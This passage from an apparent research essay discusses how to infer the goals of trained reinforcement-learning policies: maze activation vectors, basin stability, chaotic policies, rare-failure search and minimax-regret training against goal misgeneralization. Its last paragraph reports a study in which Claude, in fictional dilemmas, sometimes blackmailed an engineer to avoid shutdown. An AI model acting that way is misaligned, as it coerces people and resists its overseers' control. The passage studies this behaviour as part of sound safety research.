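| No goal | Learned reactions happen to lead to both places | It finds new routes when the usual ones fail |

We can't distinguish between the first two from endpoints alone. Suppose the cheese attracts the policy with strength a(e) in environment e, and the corner attracts it with strength b(e). A policy that follows the stronger attraction ends up in the same places as one with the single goal "the cheese if a(e) is greater than b(e), otherwise the corner". We can rewrite any set of competing goals as a single goal in this way, as long as each environment has a single strongest goal.

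Mini and colleagues favour the view that the policy has several goals, based on evidence from inside the network. They recorded the network's activity in a maze with the cheese and again without it, and called the difference the cheese vector. Subtracting this vector while the policy ran made the policy much less likely to turn towards the cheese at the decision square. They built a second vector from a maze with a path to the extreme top right, and adding it made the policy more likely to head for that corner. Applying both changes at once produced both effects, which suggests that the network handles the two destinations at least partly separately.

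But subtracting the cheese vector usually had the same effect as hiding the cheese, so it may have removed information about where the cheese was instead of weakening a desire for it. An agent whose only goal was cheese, and which searched the corner whenever it saw none, would react the same way. A simple contest between cheese-seeking and corner-seeking also doesn't explain why adding the cheese vector didn't increase cheese-seeking, or why subtracting the corner vector didn't reduce corner-seeking.

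The policy often passes by cheese that is far from the usual region, which is hard to explain if it purely seeks cheese. A failure to register the cheese is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because channel 55, which Mini and colleagues edited, tracks the cheese in different parts of the maze. Training explains the behavior better. When the cheese could be anywhere in a 5-by-5 region, the mouse had to get to that region and then find the cheese inside it, so both habits earned reward, whereas going to the corner square was enough when the cheese was always there. This fits the finding that the networks with n = 1 and n = 2 didn't pursue cheese outside the top right 5-by-5 region.

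The first stage in Elliott and colleagues' room is a clear example of a policy without a goal. The agent drifts into the top left corner from every square, so the corner's basin is the whole room, but the agent ignores everything it sees. A wall that it could get round only by moving right or down would stop it permanently. It is harder to argue that the cheese policy has no goal, because reaching either destination in an unfamiliar maze takes some ability to navigate. But in some mazes it reaches neither, so it may instead have learned a collection of imperfect reactions.

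Shah and colleagues avoid part of the dispute by defining goals relative to a setting. They count a policy's behaviour as consistent with a goal in a given setting if the policy performs the corresponding task well there. Several goals may qualify, and the policy needn't represent any of them. An analyst can therefore say that the policy pursues cheese in one group of mazes and the corner in another, without deciding how many goals the network contains.

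That freedom makes overfitting easy. With two possible endpoints in each of 20 mazes, there are over a million patterns of results, and a goal with a separate condition for every maze could fit any of them. The analyst should therefore allow only a few conditions and test them in mazes not used to choose them. The three distances partly pass this test. They support the description "usually the cheese, but less often when it is far away or far from its usual place", but predictions based on them are wrong in about one maze in six.

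## How much a finite set of tests can show

A finite set of tests can't determine what a policy would do in situations the tests didn't cover. Two policies that take the same action for every observation in the tests will show the same attractors, detours and recoveries there, even if they act differently for other observations. In a gridworld with 64 squares and four moves, for instance, tests that pass through 40 squares leave 24 unvisited, so 4²⁴ policies, or about 280 trillion, fit the results equally well.

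An analyst can close this gap in one small gridworld by listing every state. But a policy that sees its surroundings may react differently to each new layout, and a 10-by-10 board where any square may hold a wall has about 10³⁰ layouts. Runs of 200 steps also don't show what the policy would do at step 1,000, unless the full state has already repeated.

Even a very simple rule can make a policy behave differently in just those situations that nobody tested. On ordinary CoinRun levels, a policy that pursues the coin acts like one that runs right, and neither needs a special rule to act differently elsewhere. Any conclusion about untested situations therefore depends on an assumption that links them to the tested ones.

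### Treating a basin as a probability

One such assumption is that the tests are a random sample of the situations that matter. In *How basin stability complements the linear-stability paradigm* (2013), Menck, Heitzig and colleagues measure a state's stability by the volume of its basin. They interpret this volume, which they call basin stability, as the probability that the system returns to the state after a random and possibly large disturbance.

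Their simplified model of the Amazon rainforest illustrates why small disturbances aren't enough. Forest covers a share C of an area and dies at rate x. It grows at rate r, but only if C is above a threshold:

dC/dt = r(1 − C)C − xC above the threshold, and −xC below it.

If r is 1 and x is 0.2, the forest settles at 80 per cent cover. If drought raises the threshold from 0.2 to 0.7, the share of starting points that lead back to forest falls from 80 to 30 per cent, but the forest recovers just as quickly from the loss of a few trees. An analyst who gives an agent only small pushes near its attractor could likewise overlook how narrow the basin is.

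To estimate basin stability, the analyst draws n starting states at random, runs the system from each until it settles, and records the share p that reach the attractor. The standard error, which indicates how far such an estimate typically lies from the true value, is

√(p(1 − p)/n).

If 400 of 500 runs reach the attractor, the estimated probability of reaching it is 0.80, with a standard error of about 0.018. The standard error doesn't depend on the number of state variables, so a humanoid with 67 variables needs no more runs than a pendulum, although each run may take longer to settle. But unlike a Morse graph, random sampling doesn't show where the basin lies.

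Measuring small basins takes many more runs. *Potentials and Limits to Basin Stability Estimation* (Schultz, Menck and colleagues, 2016) points out that the number needed for a given relative accuracy grows roughly in proportion to 1/p, where p is the fraction of starts that the basin captures. If a trap captures one start in 1,000, there is a 61 per cent chance that 500 runs will miss it. Estimating its size with a standard error of 10 per cent of the true value would take about 100,000 runs.

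### What a clean record rules out

The same reasoning applies to tests of a candidate goal. Call a run an exception if it ends somewhere the candidate doesn't predict. If exceptions occur at rate q, the probability that n independent tests produce none is (1 − q)ⁿ. The analyst can rule out a given rate with 95 per cent confidence once this probability is 0.05 or less:

| Exception rate to rule out | Tests needed without an exception |
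|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

The confidence level means that a policy with an exception rate of 1 per cent or more would pass all 299 tests at most 5 per cent of the time. If the analyst allows one exception, 473 tests are needed instead of 299. In the experiment by Langosco and colleagues, the CoinRun agent passed through the open wall in all 114 cases. If those cases were independent, they rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, an exception rate above 2.6 per cent in levels of that kind.

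A set of tests with no exceptions supports every candidate goal consistent with the results. Passing 299 ordinary CoinRun levels would put the exception rate below 1 per cent for each of three candidate goals: reaching the coin, reaching the wall and moving right. More levels of the same kind wouldn't help to choose between them.

The tests must also be independent samples of whatever the conclusion is about. Thirty starts in each of ten mazes make 300 runs but cover only ten mazes. If the policy passes in all ten, the analyst can rule out only that it fails in more than 26 per cent of mazes.

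A change in the distribution of situations after testing weakens the result further. Suppose no situation becomes more than 50 times as common as it was in the tests. An exception rate of 1 per cent could then rise to 50 per cent, because the situations where exceptions occur might be the ones that become more common. If the policy meets situations that could never have come up in the tests, the test results put no limit on the new rate.

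### How far smoothness reaches

Random sampling doesn't settle what happens between the tested states. If runs from nearby states stay close together, however, one run also provides information about its neighbours. Nasir and Zenati use this idea to derive a certificate of stability. Let σ_max be the highest finite-time Lyapunov exponent in a region, the fastest average rate at which neighbouring runs separate. Then

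final gap ≤ e^(σ_max T) × initial gap,

where T is the number of steps. To keep the final gap below a tolerance ε, the initial gap must be smaller than

δ = ε e^(−σ_max T).

For the policy that balances a pendulum, σ_max was about 0.7158 over 20 steps within a circle of radius 1.60 around the upright resting state. An initial disturbance could therefore grow by a factor of e^14.3, or about 1.65 million. For a final tolerance of 0.05, the certificate covers only initial disturbances up to about 3 × 10⁻⁸. Covering the whole circle with certified discs, with one run at the centre of each, would take nearly 3 quadrillion runs.

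The certified disturbance is small because the calculation applies the fastest growth anywhere in the circle to every state in it, and compounds that growth over 20 steps. If σ_max were 0.1, the certificate would cover disturbances up to 0.0068, more than 200,000 times as large. Nasir and Zenati describe the exponent as low and flat for this pendulum, so most states in the circle probably tolerate much larger disturbances than the certificate guarantees.

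The certificate also covers only a single disturbance at the start, and it limits the gap between the two runs after 20 steps without establishing which attractor either will reach. σ_max itself comes from a finite set of tests, because Nasir and Zenati estimate the exponent by comparing neighbouring points on a grid. If the exponent is higher somewhere between those points, the safe disturbance is even smaller.

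### Policies that behave chaotically

For some trained policies, no useful certificate of this kind is possible over a long run. In *Enhancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Young and Pugeault (2024) tested policies from three training algorithms, SAC, TD3 and Dreamer V3, on seven simulated control tasks. In one example, an SAC policy controlled a two-legged robot in a walking task. Changing the robot's starting torso angle by 0.0005 degrees made its rewards diverge significantly from those of the unchanged run after about 50 steps, although both the policy and the simulator were deterministic.

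Behaviour is chaotic when neighbouring runs separate exponentially but stay within a limited region, called a chaotic attractor. SAC, TD3 and Dreamer V3 all produced chaotic behaviour in the four more complex tasks, in which a robot had to stand, walk or run. In the three simpler tasks, SAC and TD3 policies were stable, while Dreamer V3 policies were mildly chaotic. The trained policies caused the chaos, because with a controller that took no action, the exponent measuring how fast neighbouring runs separate was 0 in every task.

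A chaotic policy can still perform its task well. Dreamer V3 earned an average reward of 973 out of 1,000 for keeping the robot standing, with an exponent of about 0.169 per step. At that rate, a gap of 0.0001 between two starting states grows to 1 in about 55 steps, and a gap 10,000 times smaller takes about 109. Measuring the starting state 10,000 times more precisely would only double how long an analyst could predict the robot's path.

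A robot that reliably stays upright may be pursuing an upright posture even if its motion is chaotic and never repeats. A test of whether it returns to the same path after a push would miss this attractor, so the analyst has to describe the attractor as a region of states instead. But chaos can be harmful. In the walking task, tiny changes in the size of one initial disturbance led to very different total rewards.

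Young and Pugeault tried to reduce the chaos by adding a penalty to the training of Dreamer V3, an algorithm that learns a model to predict the future. The penalty applies when three predictions from the same state spread apart. The exponent fell in six of the seven tasks but became negative in only one of them. In the seventh, where a cart has to swing a pole upright, it rose from 0.015 to 0.024.

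An analyst may be able to estimate basin sizes even when individual runs are unpredictable. Schultz and colleagues simulated a driven pendulum with four main attractors, whose basins have fractal borders that remain intricate at every magnification. When they rounded the numbers in the simulation more coarsely, some runs ended in a different attractor, but the basin sizes estimated from 1,000 starts mostly stayed within one standard error of the most precise estimates. The errors moved roughly as many runs into a basin as out of it.

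The estimates were unreliable in a system with intermingled basins, where any area that contains part of one basin also contains parts of the others. Changing the numerical precision shifted them by up to 50 per cent. Schultz and colleagues recommend repeating the calculation at lower precision. If the estimate changes by less than its standard error, rounding probably isn't the main problem.

### Searching for rare failures

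Random testing spends most of its runs on situations that the policy handles well. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, developed a way to concentrate tests on situations where failure is likely. They tested simulated cars, which failed if they hit a wall, and simulated humanoids, which failed if they fell over. The typical humanoid agent failed once in about 110,000 episodes. Even 300,000 random episodes, more than the agent's training took, would have about a 7 per cent chance of revealing no failures.

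Their search works as follows:

1. Record which starting conditions made earlier, weaker versions of the agent fail during training.
2. Train a network on these records to predict the probability of failure from the starting conditions and the version of the agent.
3. Draw many starting conditions at random and run the final agent only from the one with the highest predicted risk. For the humanoid, each draw contained 10,000 conditions.
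4. Repeat with new draws until the agent fails.

The table gives the expected number of episodes needed to find one failure, as medians over five agents:

| Task | Random testing | Learned search | Median reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 1,000 | 5 | 198 times |
| Humanoid | 110,000 | 33 | 3,100 times |

A simpler method, which reran the starting conditions that had caused failures in training, also often beat random testing. But one humanoid agent no longer failed under any of those conditions, though it could still fail under others, so it isn't safe to test only on old failures.

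Finding a failure doesn't show how common failures are, because the search deliberately favours difficult cases. To estimate the failure rate in ordinary use, the analyst has to weight each result by how often its starting conditions occur there relative to the search. Suppose 1 per cent of starts in ordinary use are hard, but the analyst runs 100 hard and 100 easy tests. If 20 hard tests and no easy ones fail, the raw failure rate is 10 per cent, but the estimated rate in ordinary use is only 0.2 per cent (20 per cent of the 1 per cent of starts that are hard).

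With such weights, Uesato and colleagues needed 15,000 humanoid episodes to estimate the failure rate to within a factor of three with 95 per cent reliability, compared with 510,000 for random testing. In a comparison of 50 versions of a humanoid agent, random testing had found no failures in 36 of them by the end, so it gave no basis for choosing among those 36.

An attractor analyst could use the same search to look for exceptions to a candidate goal, but the search assumes that weaker versions of the agent fail in ways related to the final agent's failures. This is a less safe assumption for goals, because an agent's destination can change during training, as it did for the agents that first went to the corner and later to the cheese. The search also draws all its starting conditions from the training distribution, so it can find rare exceptions there but not exceptions that require a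 kind of environment the training never included.

### Searching for environments where goals diverge

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* examines a search over environments. It compares the intended goal with a proxy goal that calls for much the same behaviour in most training levels but not in some others. Distinguishing levels are those where a policy can pursue the proxy perfectly and still do badly by the intended goal. A policy's regret in a level is the gap between its reward and the best possible reward there.

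The paper first proves that ordinary training can accept the wrong goal if distinguishing levels are rare. Suppose total rewards lie between 0 and 1, and training accepts any policy whose average is within 0.01 of the best. If 1 per cent of training levels are distinguishing, a policy that always pursues the proxy can meet this standard, because even scoring 0 on those levels lowers its average by at most 0.01. If 90 per cent of later levels are distinguishing and the policy falls more than 0.8 short of the best reward on each, its average shortfall will exceed 0.72.

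Minimax regret training instead looks for the policy whose worst-case regret is smallest. The main theorem is that if a policy's worst-case regret is within ε of the lowest possible, its average reward is within ε of the best possible under every distribution of levels from the same space. This is because a policy that can see which level it is in could act optimally in all of them, so the lowest possible worst-case regret is zero. A policy within ε of that minimum has a regret of at most ε in every level, so its average regret is at most ε however often each level occurs.

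This overcomes the problem of changing distributions, but only within the chosen space of levels. The space must include the distinguishing levels, and the reward must correctly reflect the intended goal in them. If the policy can't fully observe the level, the guarantee is weaker. The theorem also requires the true maximum regret, whereas a practical search finds only the worst level it encounters and may miss worse ones.

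The researchers compared ordinary training on random levels with training in which an adversary repeatedly selected levels with high estimated regret. They used three gridworlds. In two of them, one with cheese usually in a corner and one with keys and chests, ordinary training led to goal misgeneralization until distinguishing levels made up about 10 per cent of the training levels. In the third, where the cheese usually lay on a dish, about 1 per cent was enough.

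All the regret-based methods learned the intended goal in the corner gridworld when 1 per cent of levels were distinguishing. The strongest method also edited existing levels to create similar ones and calculated the best possible reward exactly. It remained robust in all three gridworlds when only 1 training level in 100,000 was distinguishing.

The weaker versions failed when distinguishing levels were too rare, because the adversary can't select a level it hasn't encountered. In the main experiments, the edits couldn't turn an ordinary level into a distinguishing one. When the edits could do this, the method could prevent misgeneralization even if the original training levels included no distinguishing ones. Whether a search succeeds therefore depends on which changes it can make as well as how many levels it tries.

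Errors in estimating regret caused another failure. When the exact best reward wasn't available, the researchers substituted the highest reward the agent had ever earned in the level. If an agent could open three chests but has never opened more than one, opening one again gives an estimated regret of zero, even though it missed two. In the keys-and-chests gridworld, the level-editing method with this estimate did worse than ordinary random training. High rewards were hard to achieve by chance there, so the adversary did not select some useful levels.

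An analyst could also test a finished policy by searching for levels where its regret is high. However, regret is measured against the intended reward, so high regret on a level doesn't show whether the policy pursues another goal or has lost its competence.

### When the policy has already met the tests

Passing every test is weaker evidence if the developer used the tests to choose the policy. Suppose 20 policies each have an exception rate of 1 per cent, and each faces 299 independent tests. On average, about one will pass every test by luck. If the developer keeps only that policy and reports its result as though it were the only one tested, the stated 95 per cent confidence is wrong. The developer can correct this by testing the chosen policy on new cases.

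Training on the tests can make them even less informative. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested whether Anthropic's language model Claude, acting as an agent in fictional dilemmas, would do things like blackmail an engineer to avoid a shutdown. Training on similar dilemmas reduced the rate of such behaviour from 22 to 15 per cent, and more and better examples reduced it to about 1 per cent, but separate automated audits found no corresponding improvement. Training on a much smaller set of conversations in which the model advised users on ethical problems achieved the same improvement on the test and did better on an audit. Similarly, if a developer trains a policy on moved coins and open walls until it passes, its attractors in those levels are no longer good evidence of where it would go in others. The analyst should therefore keep some kinds of perturbation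 out of training and model selection, and replace them once they have influenced either.
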